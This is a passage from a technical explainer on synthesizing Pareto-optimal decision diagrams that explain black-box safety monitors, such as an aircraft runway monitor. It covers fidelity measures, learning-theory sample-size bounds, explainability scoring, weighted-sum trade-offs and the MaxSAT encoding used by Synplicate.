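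If w is very large, a diagram that always gives "alert" scores better than one that misses a single alert, even though it explains nothing. For this reason, w should not be set as high as possible, even when safety comes first. Extra alerts can also be dangerous. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) considers a monitor that rejects unsafe landing sites for a drone in trouble, where recall is the share of unsafe sites that the monitor rejects. The paper notes that low precision is also a hazard, because a drone that keeps rejecting safe sites takes too long to land.

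Recall in the drone paper compares the monitor with the ground, whereas recall in the table above compares a diagram with a monitor. Even a diagram with perfect recall copies the monitor's mistakes. To judge the monitor itself, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures:

- Safety gain is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes, found by comparing the system with and without it.
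- Residual hazard is the amount that remains, found by comparing the monitored system with an ideal one. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor.
- Availability cost is the amount of useful operation that the monitor prevents.

The aircraft-landing paper uses the same measures and gives an idea of their typical values. Its image detector made errors on roughly 20% of images. Together, the monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Anyone considering replacing a monitor with its diagram could compare the two on these measures, using real or simulated runs.

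These measures can also account for how serious each error is. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* adopts them for its fuzzy-rule monitor because accuracy, recall and precision treat every misperception as equally hazardous. Sample weights could also reflect severity, so that a missed alert counts for more if the plane left the runway in the corresponding simulated run than if it drifted slightly over the 2.5-metre limit.

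Small groups of inputs can disappear from a diagram even when no label is rare. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) studied a decision system that refuses every member of one subgroup, although its members are otherwise like everyone else. They found that the system's operator can push the question about group membership as far down the surrogate tree as they like, although they had expected it to appear at one of the first levels. A diagram limited to a few questions could then omit it. An assessor who suspects this can bypass the tree and query the black box on pairs of applicants who differ only in group membership.

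### How many samples the search needs

A search that compares many diagrams on a few samples will find some that match the black box by luck. Suppose that 1,000 diagrams each have a true fidelity of 85% and make their errors independently. On 333 samples, the best of them will score about 91% on average. Real diagrams make overlapping errors, so the effect is usually weaker, but the best score still tends to be higher than that diagram's true fidelity.

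Torfah and colleagues choose the sample size with two bounds from learning theory. The symbols are:

- m, the number of samples, drawn independently from one distribution
- N, the number of diagrams in the class that the search covers
- ε, the tolerated loss of fidelity, such as 0.05 for five percentage points
- δ, the tolerated probability that the samples are misleading and the guarantee fails
- log, the natural logarithm.

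The first bound assumes realizability, an exact match somewhere in the class:

m ≥ log(N/δ) / ε.

The bound comes from limiting the probability that a bad diagram, one that disagrees with the black box on more than a share ε of inputs, matches every sample. A bad diagram matches one random sample with probability below 1 − ε, and all m samples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N bad diagrams, so the probability that any of them matches every sample is below N × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound. With that many samples, a diagram that matches them all has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

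If no diagram matches the black box exactly, the search can't discard every diagram that makes a mistake. It has to compare error rates, which takes far more data. The bound becomes

m ≥ 2 × log(2N/δ) / ε².

With this many samples, the score of every diagram in the class is within ε/2 of its true fidelity, with probability at least 1 − δ. The true fidelity of the diagram with the best score is then at most ε below the highest in the class. Torfah and colleagues note that this diagram may still match the black box poorly, because even the best diagram in the class may be a poor match.

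They used the first bound, with δ = 0.05 throughout. They do not explain how they counted the diagrams, but their count can be calculated from the formula and their sample sizes.

| Black box | Samples for ε = 0.05 | Samples for ε = 0.03 | Class size implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway monitor | 333 | 555 | about 850,000 |
| Loan network | 365 | 608 | about 4.2 million |
| Theorem-prover network | 338 | 703 | about 1.1 million, then about 72 million |

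Both sample sizes imply the same class for the first two black boxes but not for the theorem prover, which suggests that the second run used a larger class or that one of the numbers is wrong.

The runway figure also looks too low. Torfah and colleagues allowed diagrams of size 7 over the three predicates. In diagrams that test cloud first, each of the six cloud types can lead to a label or to one further test, of either time or position. Time has three values with two possible labels each, which gives 2³ = 8 functions. Position has four values, which gives 2⁴ = 16. "Always alert" and "never alert" are counted in both, so each branch has 22 possible functions. The branches are independent, so these diagrams alone give 22⁶, or about 113 million, different behaviors, and none needs more than seven tests. If the size limit includes the two labels, leaving only five tests, a similar count still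 gives about 35 million.

A class of 113 million requires 431 samples instead of 333. Undercounting the class by a factor of more than 100 therefore makes little difference, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the class size. With 333 samples, the guarantee still holds for the larger class at an ε of about 0.065.

The realizability assumption matters much more. Without it, a class of 850,000 diagrams requires about 13,900 samples, and one of 113 million requires about 17,800. Even for the smaller class, 333 samples without realizability guarantee only that the chosen diagram is within about 32 percentage points of the best in the class. The bound is pessimistic, and the true gap is probably much smaller, but the five-point guarantee depends on realizability.

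Realizability, the assumption that some diagram in the class matches the black box everywhere, is simple to test. The search returns the most accurate diagram in the class for the given samples, so if the assumption held, the top score would be 100%. The best of the published runway diagrams scores 94%, so realizability is false for the runway monitor unless another diagram in the class matched every sample.

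An exact match is doubtful for other reasons too. It would require each of the 72 cells to have only one label, and those labels to follow a pattern simple enough for seven questions to capture.

Joshi and colleagues dropped the assumption in 2025 and accepted a much looser guarantee, with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. They set one parameter of their search to ten divided by the number of samples, and its value for the runway monitor is 0.023, so they must have used about 435 samples. With ε = 0.25, a tree that scores 92% on the samples might have a true fidelity of only 67%. Their program replaced a runway tree that scored 0.916 with one that scored 0.918. That is about one extra match in 435, which is too small a difference to show which tree is closer to the monitor.

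A tolerance of five points can also be too loose for a monitor. If alerts make up 5% of runs, a diagram that misses all of them is still within ε = 0.05 of a perfect match. The 333 samples would contain about 17 alerts, so a search would almost certainly reject that diagram. But a particular kind of alert that occurs in 0.5% of runs has a 19% chance of not appearing in the samples. Reducing ε to 0.005 would deal with such cases, but it would require about 3,330 samples under realizability and 1.4 million without it.

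Weighting the samples raises the required sample size further. The bounds assume that the error on each sample lies between 0 and 1. If a missed alert counts as 10, all the weights must be divided by 10 to fit this range, and ε must also be divided by 10 to keep the same tolerance. Without realizability, that takes roughly 100 times as many samples.

### Testing one finished diagram

The large numbers come from having to protect against lucky matches among all N diagrams at once. After the search has picked one diagram, an engineer can draw new queries that played no part in the search and test that diagram alone. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, covers this case. For n independent queries, the probability that the observed fidelity differs from the true fidelity by more than ε is at most 2 × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

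n = log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 738 queries suffice. This number depends on neither the class size nor realizability. If the diagram agrees with the monitor on 664 of the 738 queries, or 90%, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the diagram's true fidelity is between 85% and 95%.

Fewer queries are often enough, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a fidelity near 50%. When the true fidelity is about 90%, the normal approximation gives a margin of five percentage points with about 140 queries. If the diagram is expected to be nearly perfect, 59 queries without a disagreement show with 95% confidence that its fidelity is above 95%.

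The test queries have to be new, because the search picked the diagram for doing well on the samples it used. The same problem arises if the engineer tests several diagrams on the new queries and keeps the best. For the runway monitor, the search with 333 samples found seven diagrams with different trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. Testing all seven together with the same margin and confidence takes 1,127 queries.

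These numbers are easy to reach when the black box is a program. The runway monitor, for example, can answer thousands of queries almost instantly. Torfah and colleagues used few samples mainly because the logical formula given to the solver grows in proportion to the number of samples. The final test doesn't involve a solver, so there is little reason to skip it or to use the smallest permissible number. It is expensive only if each answer is, for example when a large language model acts as the judge or when someone compares the diagram with real taxi runs.

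Recall and precision need a little more planning, because the guarantees in this form apply only to scores averaged over all samples. Recall is fidelity measured only on the monitor's alerts. Estimating it to within five percentage points takes 738 alerts, and if the monitor raises an alert on 5% of runs, collecting them takes about 14,800 queries. The 738 queries of the basic test would yield only about 37 alerts, which leaves a margin of 22 points either way. Precision is fidelity on the inputs that the diagram labels "alert", and measuring it takes fewer queries. The engineer can find these inputs by running the diagram, without querying the monitor, and then send 738 of them to the monitor.

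Fidelity can also be measured for each route through the diagram. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, defines the fidelity of a leaf, the label at the end of a path, as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same label to inputs that arrive there. Printing this figure beside each label would show where the errors are concentrated. The estimate is unreliable for rarely used routes. If only 20 of the 738 queries follow a route, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, and the engineer should draw more inputs that follow that route.

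All these guarantees apply only to the distribution that supplied the queries. In the first table, the position diagram has perfect fidelity in a simulator that runs only in daylight, and a million more daylight queries would confirm that score. At the airport in the same table, the monitor raises an alert on every night run, while the diagram does so only for the 2% that start far from the line, so the two agree on just 2% of night runs. The engineer could discover this with a few night queries, since the monitor accepts any time of day as input. Ten queries from each of the 72 cells, 720 in total, would catch any large error of this kind, however rare the cell is in practice. Queries can't test conditions that the monitor doesn't take as input, such as rain, so they can't show how well its alerts, or a diagram of them, would suit a wet runway.

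## Scoring simplicity and seeing the trade-off

Fidelity alone is a poor basis for choosing which diagram to show people. Allowing more nodes never lowers the best fidelity a diagram can reach, so a search that rewards only fidelity can keep adding nodes until it reaches the limit. The search also needs an explainability score, which rewards small diagrams and preferred predicates.

### What the score counts

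A program computes this score from the structure of the diagram, without asking anyone to read it. Joshi and colleagues use the following formula for trees with at most B question nodes:

explainability = (B − m) × (W + 1) + sum of the weights of the predicates used.

Here m is the number of question nodes in the tree, and W is the largest predicate weight. The user gives higher weights to the predicates they would rather see. A predicate that appears at three nodes counts three times. For the runway monitor, time has weight 4, position 3 and clouds 1, and B is 5, so each unused node adds 5 points.

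The weights can also favour questions with fewer answers. The runway weights, for example, fall as the number of answers rises. Torfah and colleagues likewise favoured predicates with fewer branches in their experiments.

With the runway weights, a larger tree can score higher than a smaller one, although Joshi and colleagues say that their formula puts size first and uses the weights only to choose between trees of the same size. Their description is true if all the weights are equal, as in the other three benchmarks in their main results, where every weight is 3 and the formula reduces to 20 − m.

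| Tree | Question nodes | Labels at the ends of paths | Score | Score with 17 points per unused node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, then position on all three branches | 4 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Position, then clouds on two branches | 3 | 14 | 15 | 39 |
| Position, then time on all four branches | 5 | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| Position, then clouds on one branch | 2 | 9 | 19 | 55 |

The first tree gets 5 points for its unused node and 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13 for its predicates, a total of 18. The second gets 10 for its two unused nodes and 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 for its predicates. Its total of 15 is worse, although the tree is smaller. The last two trees get the same score, even though one has five nodes and the other has two.

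The reason is clearer if the formula is rewritten so that every tree starts with 25 points and loses points for each node it uses: 1 for time, 2 for position and 4 for clouds. One cloud question therefore lowers the score as much as four time questions. The "+ 1" ensures that removing a node from a tree always raises its score, but this doesn't determine which of two trees with different questions scores higher.

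For smaller trees to always score higher, an unused node has to be worth more. The hardest case compares a four-node tree that uses only the least popular predicate with a five-node tree that uses only the most popular one. If an unused node is worth U points, the smaller tree scores higher when U + 4 × 1 > 5 × 4, so U must be above 16. In general, U must exceed W + (B − 1) × (W − w), where w is the smallest weight. No sensible tree tests time at every node, and for the runway trees that never repeat a question along a path, 14 is already enough. The last column of the table uses 17, so the smaller tree always scores higher there.

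The original formula isn't necessarily worse. An operator who always knows the time but can't easily tell six types of cloud apart may well prefer the four-node tree in the first row, which also has fewer labels to look through than the three-node tree. But a user who has read the description may think the weights only break ties, when they can outweigh two or three nodes.

The score also depends on how someone draws a rule, even when the labels stay the same. The runway rule from the first section scores 18 as a tree that starts with time, 20 when the repeated position node is shared, and 22 when the diagram starts with position.

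These numbers reflect somebody's preferences. Torfah and colleagues describe such measures as approximations of what the user subjectively prefers, and nobody derived the runway weights from tests of how well people understand the diagrams. In the slides for their talk, Torfah and colleagues give position a weight of 2 instead of 3 for the same monitor, which is enough to change a ranking. Under the formula, the first tree in the table scores 18 if position has weight 3 and 15 if it has weight 2. A tree that asks about time and then about clouds on two branches scores 16 either way, so the first tree ranks higher only with the weight of 3. A later section covers studies of what readers understand.

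Hu, Rudin and Seltzer instead count leaves, the labels at the ends of paths, in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019). If every question has two answers, a tree always has one more leaf than it has questions, so both counts rank trees the same way. The rankings can differ when questions have more answers, as the first two rows of the table show. Limiting depth is also common, but *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) argues for counting leaves, because nobody knows the best depth in advance and a tree with fewer leaves is preferable even at a given depth.

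In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020), Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues suggest average rule length as a possible measure of how simple a set of rules is. The equivalent for a diagram is the average number of questions a reader must answer. By that measure, the runway rule is simpler with position first, because starting with time always takes two questions.

### Three diagrams, none better than the others

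A diagram is Pareto-optimal when no other diagram in the class is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Torfah and colleagues publish three such diagrams for the runway monitor, with the explainability score scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Diagram | Fidelity | Explainability | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.61 | 0.95 | |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.89 | gains 29 points of fidelity, gives up 0.06 of explainability |
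| Detailed | 0.94 | 0.71 | gains 4 points of fidelity, gives up 0.18 of explainability |

The short diagram first tests whether it is morning. It is easy to read but explains very little. It matches 61% of the samples and is Pareto-optimal, so a diagram that gave every run the same label, which would be at least as simple, can match no more than 61%. The more common of the two labels covers at least half the samples, so the short diagram is at most 11 points better than always giving that label.

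The middle diagram is the rule about 0.5 and 2.5 metres. Torfah and colleagues consider it a healthy balance, and most operators would probably choose it. The detailed diagram suits someone who wants accuracy and doesn't mind the size. Its four extra points of accuracy amount to about 13 runs in a sample of 333, and their value depends on which runs they are. An assessor would want them if they are the alerts that the monitor raises under dark cloud.

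Pareto-optimality is relative to a class of diagrams, a set of predicates, two scores and a sample. Different predicate weights or more data can change which diagrams qualify. With 333 samples, the search found seven different pairs of scores for the runway monitor, but with 555 it found five. For the loan network, the number fell from seven to four.

### What a weighted sum misses

A simpler approach is to combine the two scores into one number and look for the diagram with the highest total. Let v be the weight on fidelity, between 0 and 1:

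total = v × fidelity + (1 − v) × explainability.

The middle diagram scores higher than the short one when 0.29v > 0.06(1 − v), or when v is above about 0.17. It scores higher than the detailed one when 0.18(1 − v) > 0.04v, or when v is below about 0.82. The middle diagram therefore scores highest of the three published diagrams for almost two thirds of the possible weights. Someone who tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would get the same diagram each time and might conclude there was no real choice to make.

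Some Pareto-optimal diagrams never have the highest weighted total, whatever the weights. A hypothetical fourth diagram with fidelity 0.92 and explainability 0.79 would be more faithful than the middle diagram and simpler than the detailed one, so none of the other three would be better on both scores. The table gives the totals for several weights.

| Weight on fidelity | Short | Middle | Fourth | Detailed | Winner |
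|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.916 | 0.891 | 0.803 | 0.733 | short |
| 0.50 | 0.780 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.825 | middle |
| 0.82 | 0.671 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.899 | detailed |
| 0.90 | 0.644 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.917 | detailed |

No value of v makes the fourth diagram the best choice, because it beats the middle one only when v exceeds 0.83, and by then it has already fallen behind the detailed one, at 0.80. On a graph of the two scores, the fourth diagram lies just below the straight line from the middle diagram to the detailed one, which passes through fidelity 0.92 and explainability 0.80. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper on software that helps people choose between conflicting goals, calls such options unsupported.

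*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that the winner of a weighted sum with positive weights is always Pareto-optimal. The reverse, that every Pareto-optimal option wins under some choice of weights, holds if the set of achievable scores has a suitable convex shape. For two scores, this means that the trade-off curve never bends inwards. With a finite collection of diagrams, the reverse is not guaranteed. In the worst case, described in the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), the whole curve bends inwards and only the two extremes can win.

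An assessor who wants the simplest diagram with at least 91% fidelity would choose the fourth one, but optimizing a weighted sum would never find it. This matters because people often think in terms of minimum requirements, although a user whose preferences really are a weighted sum would never choose that diagram.

### One answer or the whole set

Torfah and colleagues conclude that users should see every Pareto-optimal combination and choose for themselves. They also prove that, for any way of combining the scores that rewards an increase in either, the complete set includes a diagram with the best possible total. Users who have the set can therefore apply any formula afterwards, including one with minimum requirements. They couldn't recover the alternatives from a single answer.

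For comparison, they ran MinDS, which learns sets of if-then rules by minimising one combined objective, with 15 different weights. Their own method had found some interpretations that had no counterpart in the MinDS results. They also argue that trying every weight is impossible because there are infinitely many. This argument is weaker, at least with two scores, because one can search at the weight where two known diagrams tie, and either find a new diagram or learn that no weight will produce one between them. The more serious problem is that no weight will produce the unsupported diagrams.

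The case for a single objective rests on cost and convenience. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer minimise

error + λ × number of leaves,

where error is the share of wrong labels and λ is the price of a leaf. According to *MurTree* (2020), objectives of this kind go back to CART in 1984. The price has a concrete meaning, which the weight v lacks. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), for instance, uses λ = 0.005 in its examples, so an extra leaf costs as much as half a percentage point of error. The penalty also speeds up the search, because it rules out many trees in advance. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer prove that in an optimal tree at least a share 2λ of the data must reach every question.

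That bound is a drawback when the tree is meant to explain a safety monitor. With λ = 0.005, the best tree never contains a question that fewer than 1% of the samples reach. If the monitor behaves unusually under a combination of conditions that covers less than 1% of the samples, the tree can't split those samples any further, however serious the consequences of that behavior.

A badly chosen λ can also remove the explanation altogether. Yu and colleagues call the choice crucial and warn that too high a value can produce an empty set of rules. They tested several methods on 1,065 training sets with a limit of 30 minutes each. At λ = 0.5, their program finished on 1,024, while one that required a perfect match finished on only 196. But at that value, one extra condition is penalized as much as misclassifying half the training examples, and for more than 400 training sets the result was a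 single constant label.

Accuracy was also lower. On the data sets that every method could solve, the rules at λ = 0.5 classified 67% of test cases correctly on average, compared with 86% for rules that matched the training data perfectly. The high penalty on size made the problem easier partly because the rules had to explain little of the data. Yu and colleagues report that lowering the penalty generally makes the computation harder and the result more accurate.

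*MurTree* minimises the combined objective for trees by solving a sequence of problems with different numbers of nodes, which is much of the work needed to compute the whole trade-off. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026), which studies summaries of how people could change an unfavourable decision, proves that a program can compute the complete set of trade-offs exactly for trees of limited depth.

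Seeing the whole curve can also reveal a poor compromise between simplicity and accuracy. *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (2025) calculates the fewest errors possible for each number of nodes pruned from a tree and compares these with the results of standard pruning methods. In its plotted examples, one could remove more nodes than the standard methods did, with little loss of accuracy.

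For the runway monitor, showing all seven diagrams seems better. An engineer can look through them in a few minutes, and choosing between them involves judgements about risk that shouldn't be hidden in a parameter. A single objective makes more sense when a program has to produce thousands of explanations or when the full search doesn't finish.

Even the whole set is incomplete, because Torfah and colleagues keep only one diagram for each pair of scores. Their two measures don't distinguish between diagrams with identical scores, but those diagrams may test different conditions and miss different alerts. Some recent work on trees therefore collects all the good ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists them in order of quality until the user has enough. An engineer could look through such a list for a tree that checks for cloud, even if its total score is slightly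 below the best.

### Rules for choosing

Ceyhan notes that numerical weights are hard to interpret because the scales and units of the scores affect the outcome. Requirements are easier to state. One standard method is to set a minimum for every score but one and then maximise the remaining score. With the four diagrams above, a minimum fidelity of 90% selects the middle diagram, 91% the fourth and 93% the detailed one. An operator who needs the rule to fit on a cockpit card can instead fix the number of nodes and ask for the highest fidelity.

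Another method ranks the scores and uses the second only to break ties in the first. This is risky when fidelity is ranked first. The two runway trees from Joshi and colleagues that differed in fidelity by about one sample had the same explainability score, 14, but a strict ranking would have chosen the more accurate tree even if it had been far more complicated. It is better to treat fidelities within the margin of error as equal and choose the simplest of those diagrams.

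Torfah and colleagues suggest that users who don't know their requirements in advance look at one diagram and then ask for a simpler or a more accurate one until satisfied. In the first table of diagrams, moving from the short to the middle diagram lowers explainability by about 0.002 per point of fidelity gained, and moving from the middle to the detailed one lowers it by 0.045 per point, over 20 times as much. That is a good reason to stop at the middle diagram unless the last four points of fidelity include something important.

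For a safety monitor, the first requirement should usually be a limit on missed alerts. A sensible rule is to require a minimum recall, say 90% of the monitor's alerts, then choose the simplest diagram that meets it, breaking ties by precision. If this rule would select a diagram that always outputs "alert", it should also require a minimum precision.

This rule is unreliable when applied to a set computed with ordinary fidelity. In the earlier example with three invented diagrams, the selective diagram had higher fidelity than the cautious one but only 50% recall, compared with 90%. If both have the same explainability score, the search discards the cautious diagram because it isn't Pareto-optimal, even though it is the only one of the two that meets the recall requirement. The search therefore has to include the requirement, either as a constraint or by giving more weight to the samples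 with alerts.

It also helps to fix the rule for choosing a diagram before anyone sees the candidates. Otherwise, a supplier with seven diagrams might publish the one that leaves out an awkward question about cloud, and could still truthfully call it Pareto-optimal.

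## Searching for the best diagrams

A program that has the samples and the two scores still has to find the best diagrams, and there are too many to try them all. Suppose a diagram has seven question nodes with four answers each, and every answer leads to a later node or ends in a label. There are then 5,040⁴ ways to connect the nodes, or about 645 trillion, not counting the choice of predicates. Many of these diagrams are duplicates, but far too many remain after removing them.

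Torfah and colleagues describe the whole class of diagrams in one logical formula and search it with a general-purpose solver. Given enough time, their tool, Synplicate, returns a diagram for every Pareto-optimal combination of fidelity and explainability. In 2025 Joshi and colleagues introduced a faster tool, ALPO, which generates trees that are likely to be good and then checks them with a solver.

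### Turning diagrams into logic

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula over true/false variables and looks for values that make it true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, each a set of conditions joined by "or", such as "a or not b". If no values satisfy every clause, the solver proves it.

MaxSAT extends SAT by making some clauses optional and giving each optional clause a weight. The solver must satisfy every mandatory clause and maximize the total weight of the optional clauses it satisfies. Torfah and colleagues use mandatory clauses to define what a diagram is and how it labels the samples, and optional clauses to reward good diagrams. Their formula has four main kinds of variable.

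| Variable | True when |
|---|---|
| has(i, p) | node i asks predicate p |
| goes(i, c, j) | answer c at node i leads to j, which is another node or a label |
| match(i, s) | sample s, starting at node i, ends at the label the black box gave it |
| used(i) | some route from the top of the diagram reaches node i |

Each node must have exactly one predicate, and each answer to that predicate must lead to exactly one node or label. The nodes are numbered, and a branch may lead only to a higher-numbered node or to a label, so no route can form a loop. Several branches may lead to the same node, so the formula covers diagrams with shared nodes as well as trees.

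The formula defines the match variables from the bottom up. A label matches a sample if the black box gave the sample that label. A node matches a sample if the branch the sample takes leads to a label or node that matches it. Node 1 is the top of the diagram, so match(1, s) is true exactly when the diagram agrees with the black box on sample s.

One optional clause per sample rewards a match at node 1, and one per node rewards leaving that node unused. Further clauses reward preferred predicates, but only on nodes in use. Otherwise the solver could raise the score by putting preferred predicates on nodes that no route reaches.

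Most of the formula deals with the samples. With seven question nodes, three predicates, up to six answers and two labels, the formula for the runway monitor needs 21 "has" variables and 210 "goes" variables. The 333 samples add 2,331 "match" variables, and converting the rules into clauses adds more variables.

### Two nodes and two samples

To see how these parts work together, suppose the only predicates are M (is it morning?) and B (does the plane start within 2.5 metres?), and the black box has labelled two runs.

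- Run x is in the morning and starts 2 metres out. The label is "no alert".
- Run y is in the afternoon and starts 2 metres out. The label is "alert".

The rule that node 1 has exactly one predicate takes two mandatory clauses:

has(1, M) or has(1, B)

not has(1, M) or not has(1, B).

Node 2 has the same pair of clauses. Similar clauses make each answer at node 1 lead to exactly one of node 2, "no alert" and "alert". The answers at node 2 can lead only to the two labels, because there is no later node.

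Run x answers "yes" to both predicates, so it takes the "yes" branch wherever it goes:

match(2, x) is true exactly when goes(2, yes, no alert) is true.

match(1, x) is true exactly when goes(1, yes, no alert) is true, or goes(1, yes, 2) and match(2, x) are both true.

Run y answers "no" to M and "yes" to B, so its branch depends on the predicate:

match(2, y) is true exactly when has(2, M) and goes(2, no, alert) are both true, or has(2, B) and goes(2, yes, alert) are both true.

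The rule for match(1, y) has the same form but also allows passing through node 2. used(1) is always true, and used(2) is true exactly when one of node 1's branches leads to node 2.

These rules allow 2 × 2 choices of predicates, 3 × 3 choices for the branches of node 1 and 2 × 2 for those of node 2, which makes 144 combinations. These choices determine the values of all the other variables. To compare the combinations, we give 10 points for each match, 5 for an unused node, 4 for M and 3 for B.

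| Diagram | Matches | Unused nodes | Predicates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M alone: "yes" gives no alert, "no" gives alert | 20 | 5 | 4 | 29 |
| B alone: "yes" gives no alert, "no" gives alert | 10 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| B, then M if the answer is "yes" | 20 | 0 | 7 | 27 |

The solver returns the first diagram, which has the highest total of all 144 combinations. If y were also a morning run, the two runs would give the same answers but have different labels. No diagram could match both, so the solver would have to leave one unmatched. An ordinary SAT solver that had to match every sample would report that no diagram exists.

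### From one diagram to the whole set

A single MaxSAT run maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, which can't find every Pareto-optimal diagram. To find the others, Torfah and colleagues run the solver repeatedly with a hard constraint that keeps the explainability score within a given range. The formula adds up the weights in binary and compares the sum with the range's limits. They could have constrained fidelity instead, but the formula would have needed to add up weights for hundreds of samples rather than a few nodes.

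Each range has a floor, a level of fidelity that simpler diagrams have already reached. A diagram in the range is worth keeping only if its fidelity is above the floor.

1. Start with all explainability scores from 0 to 1 and a floor of 0.
2. Ask the solver for the diagram with the highest total in the range. If there is none, the range is finished.
3. If the diagram's fidelity is above the floor, keep it and split the range. Search the scores below its explainability score with its fidelity as the new floor, and the scores above with the old floor.
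4. Otherwise discard the diagram and search only the scores below its own, with the same floor.
5. Repeat until no ranges are left.

For example, suppose the class contains only the four runway diagrams from the discussion of weighted sums and a spare diagram with fidelity 0.88 and explainability 0.85. The spare diagram is worse than the middle one on both scores. Each solver run gives the two scores equal weight, and scores come in steps of 0.01.

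| Search | Explainability range | Floor | Diagram found (fidelity, explainability) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | middle (0.90, 0.89) | keep |
| 2 | 0 to 0.88 | 0.90 | spare (0.88, 0.85) | discard |
| 3 | 0 to 0.84 | 0.90 | fourth (0.92, 0.79) | keep |
| 4 | 0 to 0.78 | 0.92 | detailed (0.94, 0.71) | keep |
| 5 | 0.90 to 1 | 0 | short (0.61, 0.95) | keep |
| 6 to 10 | the five remaining gaps | various | none | finished |

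In the second search, the spare diagram has a total of 1.73 and the fourth has 1.71, so the solver returns the spare one. The algorithm discards it because its fidelity is below the floor. The algorithm also skips scores from 0.85 to 0.88. This is safe because any diagram in that range with fidelity above 0.90 would have had a higher total than the spare one, and the solver would have returned it instead.

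The third search finds the fourth diagram, which no weighted sum over the whole set can select. The search returns it because the range excludes the middle diagram. Other positive weights would change the order of the searches but not the final set. For example, with nearly all the weight on fidelity, the first search would return the detailed diagram, and a search of the range above that diagram would return the fourth diagram.

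### What the guarantees cover

Torfah and colleagues prove that every diagram the algorithm keeps is Pareto-optimal (soundness) and that the final set includes one diagram for every Pareto-optimal pair of scores (completeness).

One diagram dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The first claim holds because no diagram the algorithm keeps is dominated. A diagram that wins its search can't be dominated by another in the same range, because the other would have had a higher total. A dominating diagram would therefore need an explainability score above the range. But no diagram above the range has fidelity higher than the floor, and the algorithm keeps a winner only if its fidelity is above the floor, so no diagram above the range can match the winner's fidelity. The published proof mainly explains why discarding is safe, while this argument shows why the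 kept diagrams are not dominated.

Completeness depends on the explainability score having a finite number of values. Torfah and colleagues round the weights to hundredths, so the score has at most 101 values between 0 and 1. Each diagram the solver finds removes at least one value from the remaining ranges, and no step removes a value that could still belong to an undiscovered Pareto-optimal diagram. The search must therefore end with the complete set of Pareto-optimal diagrams.

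Both guarantees apply only to the chosen class, scores and samples, and only the statistical bounds discussed earlier connect the samples to the black box as a whole. If the solver runs out of time while searching one range, some Pareto-optimal diagrams may be missing, but those already found are still Pareto-optimal as long as their floors were right.

Another assumption is that the solver has no bugs. Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, made a solver for problems with several objectives write a proof that a separate program can check. They report that this adds a reasonable amount of running time. An assessor could then confirm, without trusting the solver, that no better diagram satisfies the formula. The assessor would still have to check that the formula describes the diagrams and samples correctly.

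### Running times in 2021

Torfah and colleagues tested Synplicate on the runway monitor, the loan network and the theorem-prover network, with diagrams of size 7. They used a quad-core computer with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the times in seconds for Synplicate and MinDS, the rule-learning tool mentioned earlier.

| Black box | Samples | Pareto-optimal / explored | Synplicate median | Synplicate slowest | MinDS median | MinDS slowest |
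|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 338 | 4 of 20 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Theorem prover | 703 | 3 of 28 | 3.6 | 18.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Runway monitor | 333 | 7 of 25 | 5.7 | 388.5 | 7.6 | 364.5 |
| Runway monitor | 555 | 5 of 26 | 11.2 | 616.5 | 9.7 | 757.6 |
| Loan network | 365 | 7 of 27 | 9.0 | 387.6 | 1.2 | 25.8 |
| Loan network | 608 | 4 of 27 | 18.0 | 1,299.2 | 0.8 | 52.4 |

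Half of the searches took 18 seconds or less in every setting, but the slowest took almost 22 minutes. The solver took less than a second to establish that a range contained no diagram, so the empty searches at the end of the trace add little time. Most of the time goes into finding the best diagram in a range that has many.

More samples can slow the hardest searches. For the loan network, 1.7 times as many samples more than tripled the longest search time. The number of predicates is a poor guide to difficulty, since the search was fastest for the theorem prover, which has six, while the runway monitor has three. The theorem prover's predicates are different partitions of only two features, though, and they divide the inputs into just 16 cells, compared with 72 for the runway monitor and 48 for the loan network.

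Merging samples that share a cell and a label could also shrink the formula. Such samples take the same route through every diagram, so their match variables always have the same values. One sample could stand for the whole group, with a weight equal to the group's size. The runway monitor has 72 cells and two labels, so it would never need more than 144 weighted samples. Without the realizability assumption, the same class of diagrams requires about 13,900 samples, but even these would fit into a smaller formula than the one for 333 separate samples. Unequal weights can make a MaxSAT problem harder, so someone would have to test whether the smaller formula is also faster to solve. The saving disappears when there are many more cells than samples.

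### How the comparison with MinDS works

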